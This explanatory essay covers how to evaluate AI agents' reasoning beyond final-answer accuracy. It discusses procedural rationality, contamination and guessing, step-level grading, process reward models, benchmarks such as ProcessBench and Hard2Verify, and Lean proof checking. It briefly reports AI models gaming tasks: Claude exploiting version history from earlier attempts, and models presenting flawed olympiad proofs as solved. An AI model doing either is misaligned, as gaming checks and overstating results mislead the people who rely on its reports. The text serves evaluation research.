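# Evaluating the rationality of AI agents beyond final-answer accuracy

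## Rationality and what a final-answer score can show

An AI agent is a system that takes in information and acts towards a goal, often over many steps and with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Most current agents use a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers and researchers rank agents mainly by final-answer accuracy, the share of test items on which the last output matches the accepted answer. This score is not enough to evaluate rationality. A rational agent reaches its answers and choices by reasoning soundly from evidence, but an agent can also produce the accepted answer by guessing, or because the question was in its model's training data.

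To go beyond a final-answer score, researchers grade an agent's intermediate steps and actions, change the problem to see whether the answer changes as it should, compare the agent's judgements with one another, and look for signs that the model had already been exposed to the test.

### Agents, benchmarks and the record of a run

*Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent" for anything from a single language model to a group of models that share tools and databases and work towards a common goal. A model that answers one multiple-choice question is an agent only in a minimal sense, unlike a system that spends hours repairing a company's software.

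A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, define it as a combination of test datasets and metrics that a research community takes to represent some task or ability. Each item in the dataset pairs an input with the desired output, and the metric summarises the system's successes and failures, usually as a single number. They reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarks from 2014 to 2024 for the European Commission's research centre. They list weak construct validity among the problems, which means that a test may not measure the ability in its name. A "reasoning benchmark" that scores only final answers may have this problem.

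An agent's trace is the intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Its trajectory is the full record of the run: the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final output. Usage varies, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) uses both words for the full record. When an agent acts as well as answers, its final message may not match what it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by saying that it has booked a flight, but it has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database.

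A perturbation is a controlled change to a test item or to an agent's surroundings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as asking the agent to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", changing the format of dates, and making a tool time out. Contamination is a model's exposure to test items, or to very similar items, before or during the test.

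### Four conditions of rationality

Jiang and colleagues distinguish rationality from reasoning, which is drawing conclusions from premises. A rational agent must also keep its conclusions consistent, fit them to the evidence and order its preferences. Jiang and colleagues take four conditions, which they call axioms, from research on human decision-making. Suppose an agent has to book a train so that its user reaches a meeting by noon.

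Information grounding requires the agent to base its decisions on facts, including what it has perceived. It should choose among the trains in the timetable it looked up. If it plans around a 9.05 departure that does not exist, it has hallucinated. Logical consistency requires the agent to avoid contradicting itself, to draw only conclusions that follow from its premises, and to make the same decision when a problem is reworded without changing its meaning. For example, it should make the same booking whether the user says "by noon" or "no later than 12.00". Invariance from irrelevant context means that irrelevant information, such as a remark about the user's last holiday, does not change the decision. Orderability of preference means that the agent can rank the available trains in the current situation and chooses the one with the best expected outcome.

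In their survey, Jiang and colleagues call these conditions "necessary, though not sufficient" for rationality. They leave out some principles from the formal theory of choice, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), and they grant that no method they discuss guarantees genuine rationality. A clear failure on one condition is therefore stronger evidence against an agent's rationality than a pass on all four is evidence for it.

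Final-answer accuracy gives little evidence of whether an agent meets these conditions. Two of them, consistency across equivalent forms and invariance, concern how an agent's answers to different versions of a problem relate, so a benchmark that poses every problem once cannot test them, however high the score. Orderability also takes several choices to observe. Accuracy can miss even a failure of grounding, which might be expected to produce a wrong answer, because an agent can invent a fact and still choose the accepted option.

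Jiang and colleagues complain that existing evaluations mostly measure final performance and neglect the intermediate steps, which they consider the most interesting part. They want tests of rationality itself that tolerate perturbations, avoid contamination and account for token bias, a predictable shift in a model's answers caused by words that don't affect the logic. That was the situation in early 2025, and practice has changed since. Anthropic describes grading the trajectory as an ordinary part of agent testing. For example, code can verify which tools the agent called, or a second model can score the agent's conduct against a written rubric. But when NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are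 only beginning to emerge".

### A good choice and a good way of choosing

People distinguished between judging a decision and judging how someone reached it long before language models existed. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Herbert Simon observed that economists and psychologists meant different things by "rationality". Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the actor's goals within the given conditions and constraints, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

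Herbert Simon illustrates the difference between substantive and procedural rationality with a diet problem. Someone wants the cheapest set of foods that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories within bounds, and knows every food's price and composition. Given that goal, only one diet is substantively rational, and anyone who picks it has chosen well, however they found it. A student of procedural rationality would be much less interested in the diet than in the method for finding it.

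Final-answer accuracy measures substantive rationality fairly well for problems like the diet problem. Simon thought the substantive standard was unworkable for harder problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. A best route exists, but the number of possible routes grows so fast that no computer can search them all once the list is long. A theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient procedures for finding good routes. Orderability would be too strict a condition for any agent facing such a problem if it were read as requiring the agent to rank every option.

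Luck is another reason the two kinds of rationality can differ. Simon reports experiments in which people had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence made up of 70% one symbol and 30% another. The best policy is to predict the common symbol every time, which succeeds 70% of the time. People almost never do this. They look for a pattern and guess each symbol about as often as it appears, which succeeds 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A poor procedure therefore gives a correct prediction more often than not, and an examiner who saw only one correct prediction could not tell which policy produced it. Someone using the best policy is still wrong 30% of the time.

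Memory can be part of a rational procedure. Simon drew on studies of expert chess players, which found that they seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move. They need so few because they have memorised a large collection of common patterns of pieces and ways of exploiting them, and Simon put this store at the core of their procedural rationality. But a player who recognises a pattern still has to apply it to the position on the board. Recalling "item 47, answer C" requires no such step, and it raises an agent's score on item 47 without helping it with any other problem.

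### The machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no test of outputs, however long and varied, would make questions about procedure unnecessary. He was considering a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The definition says that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

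Block's counterexample starts from the fact that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. With unlimited time and money, a large team of programmers could list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth line. It can reply sensibly to anything for the full hour. Yet the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", as Block put it, because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

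He also gives an example that doesn't involve a machine. A man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. Jones plays brilliantly, but his moves are no evidence that he is intelligent.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. He calculates that if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's test takes 100 of them, the list runs to 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is. That seems a fair answer for a philosophical definition. The objection would be strong for a practical test, but benchmarks are much smaller than conversations, and a lookup table for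 100 published four-option questions holds only 100 letters.

The philosopher Ben-Yami rejects Block's argument in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. In his view, the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, and the nature of its inner processes is irrelevant. If Block is right, an examiner has reason to look at how an agent arrives at its answers. If Ben-Yami is right, the examiner may look only at behaviour but should look at enough of it. This is workable in practice, because a small lookup table fails as soon as somebody changes the questions. Neither position supports relying on a single score from a fixed list of questions. Block also did not think that an intelligent system must work the way people do. He was willing to call Martians with a quite different psychology intelligent, and his argument excludes only certain ways of producing behaviour. By the same reasoning,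 an agent whose steps look odd to a human reader may still be reasoning soundly.

### Four routes to an unsupported right answer

Guessing is the simplest route to a correct answer. A blind guess on a question with four options is right one time in four, and an agent that can rule out one or two wrong options will do better.

A model can also reach a right answer by recall. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point to an item in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, that asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance". A reader who had never met the term could not work it out from the question, so a right answer mostly reflects a stored definition. Contamination makes recall possible even on questions that do call for reasoning, because a model that has already seen the item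 and its answer does not have to solve it.

An agent can also answer correctly by using a shortcut, a feature of the data that goes along with the right answer without being a reason for it. In a commonsense test that Nwadike and colleagues quote, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". A model can pick the right one just by associating "people" with "populated". Agents with tools can also find shortcuts in their environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts at the task.

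Finally, errors can cancel out. Suppose a school has 12 boxes of 15 pencils and hands out 30. It has 180 − 30 = 150 left. An agent that multiplies 12 by 15 and gets 170, then misreads 30 as 20, also arrives at 150, and a grader who checks only the last number marks it correct.

These routes lack a series of steps that leads from the problem to the answer. Nwadike and colleagues describe reasoning as a kind of search in which the next step and when to stop depend on what the system has found so far. Because different processes can produce the same answer, they consider accuracy alone weak evidence of that search. They recommend examining the trace for validity (whether the steps are correct) and faithfulness (whether the model relied on them). How often right answers rest on wrong steps varies with the model and the task.

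A final-answer score can include many points that do not come from sound reasoning. Suppose an agent takes a test of 100 four-option questions. It reasons soundly on 60 and gets those right, then guesses blindly on the other 40 and can expect to get 10 right. Its expected score is 70, including 10 points from luck. Now suppose the test had leaked and the agent remembers the answers to 30 of those 40 questions. It guesses on the last 10, with an expected 2.5 correct, so its expected score rises to 92.5 even though its reasoning is no better. Of those points, 32.5 come from recall or luck.

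An examiner can correct for the luck. If *s* is the number of questions that the agent solves soundly and *m* the number that it remembers, then

expected score = *s* + *m* + (100 − *s* − *m*) / 4,

which rearranges to *s* + *m* = (4 × score − 100) / 3. A score of 70 gives 60, and a score of 92.5 gives 90. (These are averages. With 40 blind guesses the number of hits has a standard deviation of about 2.7, so anything from 67 to 73 would be unremarkable for the first test.) The trouble is that the correction yields only the sum of *s* and *m*. An agent that solved 90 questions and remembered none would have the same expected score as this one, and so would an agent that remembered 90 and solved none. No amount of care with the scores alone will separate them.

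### If only the results matter

Many users would care only that the agent processed their refund or fixed their bug, and would leave its methods to the developer. Anthropic takes a moderate version of this view. Its engineers found that tests requiring particular tool calls in a particular order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test designers had not thought of. They advise that it is often better to grade what the agent produced. In one flight-booking task, the company's model Opus 4.5 found a better solution for the customer through a loophole in the airline's policy, but failed the test as written.

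The same engineers still do not trust a score until someone has read some of the trajectories, partly because a final-answer score can also be too low. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark. The grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some tasks had ambiguous instructions, and others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs to the test, and with a less restrictive program around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%.

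Average accuracy is a poor guide even for someone who cares only about results. Rabanser and colleagues argue that users need reliability, and they borrow its components from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable agent behaves the same way from run to run, holds up under perturbation, signals when it is likely to fail, and does limited damage when it does fail. To measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are, they compute (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the agent's success rate over repeated runs, and then average over the tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, while one that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest scores 1. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but only the second lets users learn which tasks they can rely on it for. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability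 had brought only small improvements in reliability.

Repeated runs expose guessing, because a guess that is right in one run may be wrong in the next, but they don't expose recall. In the 100-question example, if the agent guesses afresh each time, its consistency over many runs is 0.70 before the leak (60 questions at 1 and 40 at 0.25) and 0.925 after it. The remembered answers make the agent look more consistent as well as more accurate. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the 30 remembered answers don't help. The agent reasons soundly on 60 questions and guesses on 40, so its expected score is 70. A user who took 92.5 as a forecast without considering how the agent reached its answers would, on average, see over 20 more wrong answers than predicted.

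## Scoring the steps of a written argument

When the final-answer score can't separate sound answers from lucky or remembered ones, an examiner can use step scoring to evaluate the trace. The examiner splits the trace into steps, chooses criteria for a good step, grades each step and combines the grades into a score for the whole argument. This score applies only to the argument as written. Testing for faithfulness, meaning whether the model relied on that argument to reach its answer, requires other methods.

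### Splitting the trace

The simplest rule starts a new step at every sentence or blank line. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that the layout of a trace depends on the examples the model learned from. Under this rule, a step may be one calculation for one model and a long paragraph for another. This matters when the score is the share of correct steps. If two models make the same single mistake in the same solution, but one writes it in four steps and the other in ten, the first scores 75% and the second 90%.

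*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well graders find errors in solutions to mathematics problems. To make the steps more consistent before grading, the researchers removed the line breaks from every solution and had a language model insert new ones where a logically complete step ended. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

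### What makes a step good

Lee and Hockenmaier surveyed the criteria in use and sorted them into four: factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A short problem shows the differences. Pens cost £3 each, and Ana buys four and pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get? A sound solution has three steps:

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = £12.
2. Ana pays with a £20 note.
3. Her change is 20 − 12 = £8.

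Factuality means that a step agrees with the information supplied with the question. (An earlier version of the survey calls this groundedness.) If step 2 becomes "Ana pays with a £50 note", it fails this test, even though the next step can correctly derive £38 from it.

Validity means that a step contains no error of logic or calculation. "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = £14" is invalid.

To be coherent, a step must use only what earlier steps supply. Without step 1, step 3 is incoherent because it subtracts a 12 that no earlier step derived. Step 3 is still valid, because a reader can work out the 12 from the question.

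Utility measures how much a step helps reach the answer. The sentence "Two £20 notes would be worth £40" is true and easy to follow, but it doesn't help Ana. The padded solution and the one with the missing step both end in £8, so a final-answer check would pass them.

Coherence is the most subjective of the four. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a collection of science explanations that contains the step "A part of something is present in that something". Two groups of researchers disagreed on whether to label this step necessary.

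In the literature, a step's utility means either progress along a known solution or the chance that a solver who continues from that step will reach the right answer. The second is easy to measure because it needs only an answer key and a model to continue from the step. But it can conflict with validity, because a solver may recover from an invalid step.

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReasonEval, a grader that scores validity and redundancy separately. For each step, it estimates three probabilities: that the step is correct and useful, that it is correct but makes no progress, and that it is wrong. The validity score is the sum of the first two, and the redundancy score is the second. A step with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 therefore gets 0.95 for validity and 0.25 for redundancy.

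Redundant steps proved much harder to detect than invalid ones. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the version of ReasonEval that was best at finding invalid steps scored 92.8 on them but only 67.3 on redundant ones. No version scored above 72.2 on redundant steps. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) notes that standard process reward models still often give good scores to steps that are correct but unnecessary.

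### People and reference solutions

Researchers judge automatic graders against expert readers, who take a long time to label steps. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) required over 500 hours of human work to label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, or more than 16 minutes a step.

Experts also disagree. For ProcessBench, three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics used a reference solution to look for the first wrong step in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more annotators joined until three agreed. The researchers still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. The first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions kept from the hardest set. Human labels are therefore least reliable on the hardest problems.

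A reference solution makes grading quicker, because the grader only has to compare the trace with a list of expected steps. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, wrote such lists for a benchmark of 150 problems. Each list contains between two and ten intermediate claims that lead to the answer. Human annotators then scored each trace out of 10:

score = 7 × *M* / *N* + *A* − penalties

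Here *N* is the number of reference steps, *M* is the number the trace covers correctly, and *A* is 3 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Annotators can deduct up to one point each for redundancy, lack of rigour and an early error. If the first critical error comes at step *k*, the early-error penalty is 1 − (*k* − 1)/*N*. The score can't fall below 0.

A trace that covers three of five reference steps and reaches the right answer scores 7 × 3/5 + 3 = 7.2 before penalties. If its first critical error is at step 4, it loses 0.4, for a final score of 6.8. A trace that reaches the right answer without covering any reference steps scores at most 3, so this rubric gives a lucky guess far less credit than final-answer accuracy does.

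The rubric gives low scores to valid solutions that don't follow the reference solution. Suppose the problem is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the reference solution has five steps: pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on; note that each pair adds up to 101; count 50 pairs; write the total as 50 × 101; and get 5,050. Another solver multiplies the average of the numbers, 50.5, by 100. This solution is sound, but it covers only the last reference step, so it scores 1.4 + 3 = 4.4. A solver who follows the reference solution but miscalculates 50 × 101 as 5,500 covers four steps and scores 5.6 − 0.2 = 5.4, one point more than the solver who got the correct answer.

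Human annotators may give credit that a literal reading of the rubric would deny. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues tested a judge model, a language model that grades other models' work, by giving it either the reference steps or only the final answer. Its agreement with human scores, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.436 with the steps and 0.608 with only the answer. The researchers suspect that without the steps the judge was more willing to accept valid alternatives, as people are. Xia and colleagues had already warned that no single reference solution is reliable, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. An examiner can partly address this by listing only claims that every correct solution must establish, but many problems have few such claims besides the answer.

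### Judge models and process reward models

A judge model can work without a reference solution. The examiner gives it the problem and the trace, and asks it to grade the whole argument, grade one step, or identify the first wrong step. The judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

A process reward model is trained to give each step a score. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a number. They then need many labelled steps to train it. A judge model can provide the labels, or people can, as they did for PRM800K, a public collection of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Many developers estimate the labels by sampling continuations, a method that needs no human labels and that a system called Math-Shepherd made popular.

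In this method, the developer cuts the trace off after a given step and has a language model finish the solution several times. The label is the share of these continuations that end in the accepted answer:

label = continuations that reach the accepted answer / all continuations

Suppose Ana's solution begins "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = £14", and a model writes eight continuations. Two use the 14 and answer £6. The other six correct the multiplication and answer £8, so the step's label is 6/8 = 0.75. If the developer counts every step above 0.5 as correct, the process reward model is trained to score "4 × 3 = £14" as correct.

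A stronger model more often recovers from a bad step and reaches the right answer, so using one to write the continuations can make the labels less accurate. But if a problem is too hard for the model, even a correct step gets a label near 0. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues add that some continuations reach the right answer through wrong steps, which also inflates the labels. According to Pandit and colleagues, process reward models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct.

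Xia and colleagues trained the same base model, Mistral-7B, on each kind of label. The version trained on human labels scored 85.1 at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, on the same scale from 50 to 100. The Math-Shepherd version scored 77.3, even though it had nearly six times as many labelled solutions. Noise in the sampled labels is the most likely explanation for the gap, but the comparison is imperfect because the human labels also had a third category for useless steps.

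A process reward model usually grades each step from only the problem and the steps so far. This makes it harder to grade recent reasoning models, which often try an idea, abandon it and come back. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built a grader that is also given its own verdicts on the earlier steps and the text of the later ones. Adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the grader put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%. Much of this gain came from no longer penalising detours that later steps justified. That seems right for judging how an agent searches for a solution, though an editor judging a finished proof would want the detours removed.

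### From step grades to one score

The examiner still has to combine the grades. Suppose four steps of a solution score 0.99 each and the fifth scores 0.20. The average is a respectable 0.83, but one bad step can ruin an argument. The minimum (0.20) and the product (0.19) both reflect this. The product also penalises length. Twenty steps that each score 0.95 have a minimum of 0.95 but a product of only 0.36.

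The method for combining step scores into one score varies with the grader. In its experiments, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores from graders trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and takes the minimum for graders that output other kinds of score. ReasonEval takes the minimum for validity and the maximum for redundancy. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues found that averaging makes models harder to tell apart. When they averaged the verdicts of a process reward model, the worst of 14 models got 77% of the best model's score (6.58 against 8.50), because flawed arguments earned credit for every step that was correct on its own.

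Steps that follow an error are also hard to score. If a solver wrongly finds that *x* = 2 and then does faultless algebra with it, people can reasonably disagree about whether to count the later steps as correct. ProcessBench avoids this dispute because its task is only to find the first wrong step. Hard2Verify counts every step that depends on a mistake as wrong.

### How well graders find errors

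ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions that 12 openly available models wrote for problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. A grader must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score on each set of problems is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2*EC*/(*E* + *C*), where *E* is its accuracy on flawed solutions and *C* its accuracy on sound ones. A grader that finds no errors in any solution has *C* = 100 and *E* = 0, so it scores 0. On the hardest set, Llama-3.3-70B recognised 90.5% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 28.2% of the flawed ones, for a score of 43.0.

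OpenAI's o1-mini, used as a judge model, had the highest average in the original 2024 results, at 87.9. GPT-4o scored 61.9 and Math-Shepherd 31.5. Process reward models have improved a lot since then. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B reached 78.3 in 2025, and in November 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported 75.8 for a version of GPRM about a fifth the size. Neither matches o1-mini, and Zhang and colleagues compare GPRM only with judge models from 2024 on this benchmark.

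High scores on ProcessBench don't carry over to harder material. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected recent olympiad problems, most of them asking for a proof or another open-ended answer, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. They then tested graders on the same task of finding the first error, with the same formula:

| Grader | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
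| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

The weaker graders failed because they marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 did best, with 69.7. It scored 89.5 on the easier task of deciding whether a solution contained any error, so even the best grader in the study was much better at detecting errors than at locating them.

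*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a grader detects different types of error in the steps of a solution. The researchers started from correct solutions and had GPT-4o plant errors in them. Some planted steps are redundant or circular. Others contradict a known fact or an earlier step, use a rule outside the field where it applies, state a falsehood with great confidence, leave out a necessary condition or slightly alter a true statement. A ninth category contains no errors and tests whether the grader accepts several correct solutions to the same problem. The test has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels.

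The best model in the original study scored 68.8 overall, compared with 83.8 for people. GPRM has since reached 74.6, about nine points below the human score. The gap is wider for redundant steps (69.5 against 80.2) than for steps that contradict known facts (80.3 against 84.8).

A grader can do well on the ninth category by passing everything, so the scores above 90 that most graders got there don't necessarily show that they cope well with alternative routes. MetaMath-13B scored 99.5 on that category and 49.4 overall.

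Planted errors let evaluators test one type of error at a time, but some of the labels are probably wrong. Five volunteers inspected a tenth of the items and found a little over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. Pandit and colleagues also object that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own.

### Bad arguments with right answers

Of the 2,221 flawed solutions in ProcessBench, 1,700 end in a wrong answer, so a grader that solves the problem itself and compares answers gets a strong hint that the solution is flawed. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) removed that hint by building 1,001 items from correct solutions to school and competition problems, damaging the reasoning but keeping the original answer. In some items they deleted a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on invented information. In others they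 shuffled the steps or removed an essential one. For the rest, a language model wrote a circular argument that asserted the answer in impressive language.

Nine reasoning models graded the damaged solutions from 0 to 3. The instructions reserved 3 for solutions without flaws and included six graded examples, one of them a shuffled solution with a grade of 1. Any grade below 3 counted as a detection. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, detected 25.2% of them and GPT-5 detected 51.6%. Newer models did better, with Gemini 3.1 Pro detecting 78.9% and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, detecting 83.4%.

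Yet all nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and marked down at least 97.4% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. They were much less reliable at marking down bad reasoning when the answer was right.

The researchers gave the same kinds of task to 195 people, who solved 80.8% of the problems and detected 74.5% of the damaged solutions. That gap of about six points is much smaller than the models', although the scores aren't directly comparable because people worked only on the easier, school-level problems.

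How serious these failures are depends on the type of damage. Models caught most circular arguments, but many struggled with shuffled steps and all did poorly when a step was missing. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, shuffled and missing steps are failures of coherence, which a solution can have even if each remaining step is valid. In one example, a 60-mile bicycle trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end. The solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that the stops were 25 miles apart without ever mentioning the 15. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this because the student must have used the 15 "internally". A lenient teacher might do the same, and the human graders were themselves close to chance on missing steps. But the models were instructed to be strict, so passing such solutions was still an error, though a milder one than approving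 a false calculation.

Sun and colleagues also have evidence that graders are misled by a correct final answer. For each of four open models, they took damaged solutions that the model had passed and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models reversed their verdicts in between 50% and 87% of cases. The graders' traces suggest how this happens. Models often solved the problem first, confirmed that the answer matched, and then overlooked the flaw or invented a justification for it.

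Process reward models had the same weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B detected 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of damaged solutions with right answers. It caught 91% of circular arguments but only 49% of arguments with a missing step. Sun and colleagues suspect that labels based on sampled continuations partly cause this, because a strong model can easily fill a gap or reorder scrambled steps when it continues a solution.

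In these results, graders are weakest at spotting right answers with unsupported reasoning, which matters if an examiner is using step scores to find them. A sensible precaution is to include some solutions with right answers but deliberately damaged reasoning, and count how many the grader passes. If it passes a third of them, its approval of a real solution is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

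### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof checker rejects a proof that contains an invalid step, even if the conclusion is correct. The best known is Lean, a programming language that dates from 2013 and can express both mathematical statements and their proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians formalise their work by rewriting proofs as code that Lean can verify. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and what the proof has already established, so correct steps elsewhere can't make up for a single gap. In the talk *Lean*, the system's creator, de Moura (2026), stresses that users need to trust only a small core program, the kernel, and that other programs can check the same proof independently.

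If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is a theorem, but people still have to decide whether it matches what they meant. Suppose a shop owner wants proof that no discount in the shop's system can push a price below zero. A programmer writes the claim as "price minus discount is at least 0" and represents both amounts as natural numbers, the whole numbers from 0 upwards. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 5 − 8 equals 0. Lean will accept a one-line proof because the statement is true of any two natural numbers. The proof therefore doesn't show whether the shop's system could apply an £8 discount to a £5 item.

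This risk grows when a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool from the company Axiom that lets researchers enter a problem in ordinary language. The model translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. The checker works only from the translation, so a faulty translation can yield a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. That takes far less work than reading the whole proof, so formal checking is worthwhile even when no one has time to read the proof in full.

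A checked formal proof is valid and includes every step the argument needs. It can still contain useless steps, and it includes facts about the world only if people supply them as assumptions. Checking the proof also doesn't check any prose explanation published with it, which may contain a mistake or prove more than the formal statement covers.

OpenAI's recent mathematics releases show how much proof checking still depends on readers. In August 2026 the company published solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. In October it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% of them included checkable proof code, the Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error,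 as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Lean rejects errors of this kind, provided that the formal proof includes the step where they occur.

The other 55%, or about 400 manuscripts, came without such code, so their readers depend on human experts and judge models. If each manuscript has 100 steps and experts work at the pace of the Hard2Verify annotators, reading them all once would take more than 10,000 hours.

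## How often right answers come with wrong steps

Once graders can score steps, researchers can measure the share of a model's right answers that it reached through a flawed argument. Few studies report this share. More often, they compare a model's scores on problems that ask for an answer with its scores on problems that ask for a proof.

### Answers compared with proofs

By early 2025 the leading models did about as well as the best human contestants on AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which is harder and requires full proofs. Each model tried the six problems four times. Two experts with olympiad experience marked each proof out of 7, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems. The best model, a May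 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 (30%), and seven of the 11 scored below 5%. Only one of the 168 proofs those seven wrote earned full marks.

Flawed logic was the most common fault. Models called crucial steps "trivial" and skipped them, or checked a few small cases and assumed the pattern held for all. Checking small cases can be a good way to find a numerical answer, but it doesn't prove that the pattern holds for the remaining cases. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, so a reader could not have identified the bad proofs by their tone.

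These scores don't show how often a right answer comes with a bad argument, because most of the USAMO problems have no final answer to match. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench, which has 400 olympiad problems with short answers and 60 problems that require proofs. Experts altered the short-answer problems to make recall harder, and human experts graded the proofs.

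| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

The columns cover different problems, and the proof columns give the share of available points rather than the share of problems solved. The GPT-5 row therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of the model's answers were right but only a fifth of its arguments were sound. Both Deep Think models scored higher on basic proofs than on short answers, which could not happen if the columns differed only in whether the model had to prove its answer. The models' rankings in each column are more informative than the gaps between columns. Grok 4 scored slightly higher than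 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on short answers but earned only half as many points on advanced proofs.

Proof scores rose quickly during 2025. On the six USAMO problems where the best score had been 30%, Gemini Deep Think scored 69.0% and Grok 4 Heavy 76.2% that summer. By then the problems had been public for months, and on 18 newly written problems Grok 4 Heavy scored only 11.1% and Gemini Deep Think 61.1%. (Google had used IMO-Bench while developing Deep Think, which may have helped it.) OpenAI's Lean-checked solutions to ten open problems, published in August 2026, go well beyond olympiad level. But published successes can't show how often the newest models' right answers come with bad arguments.

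### Flaws among right answers

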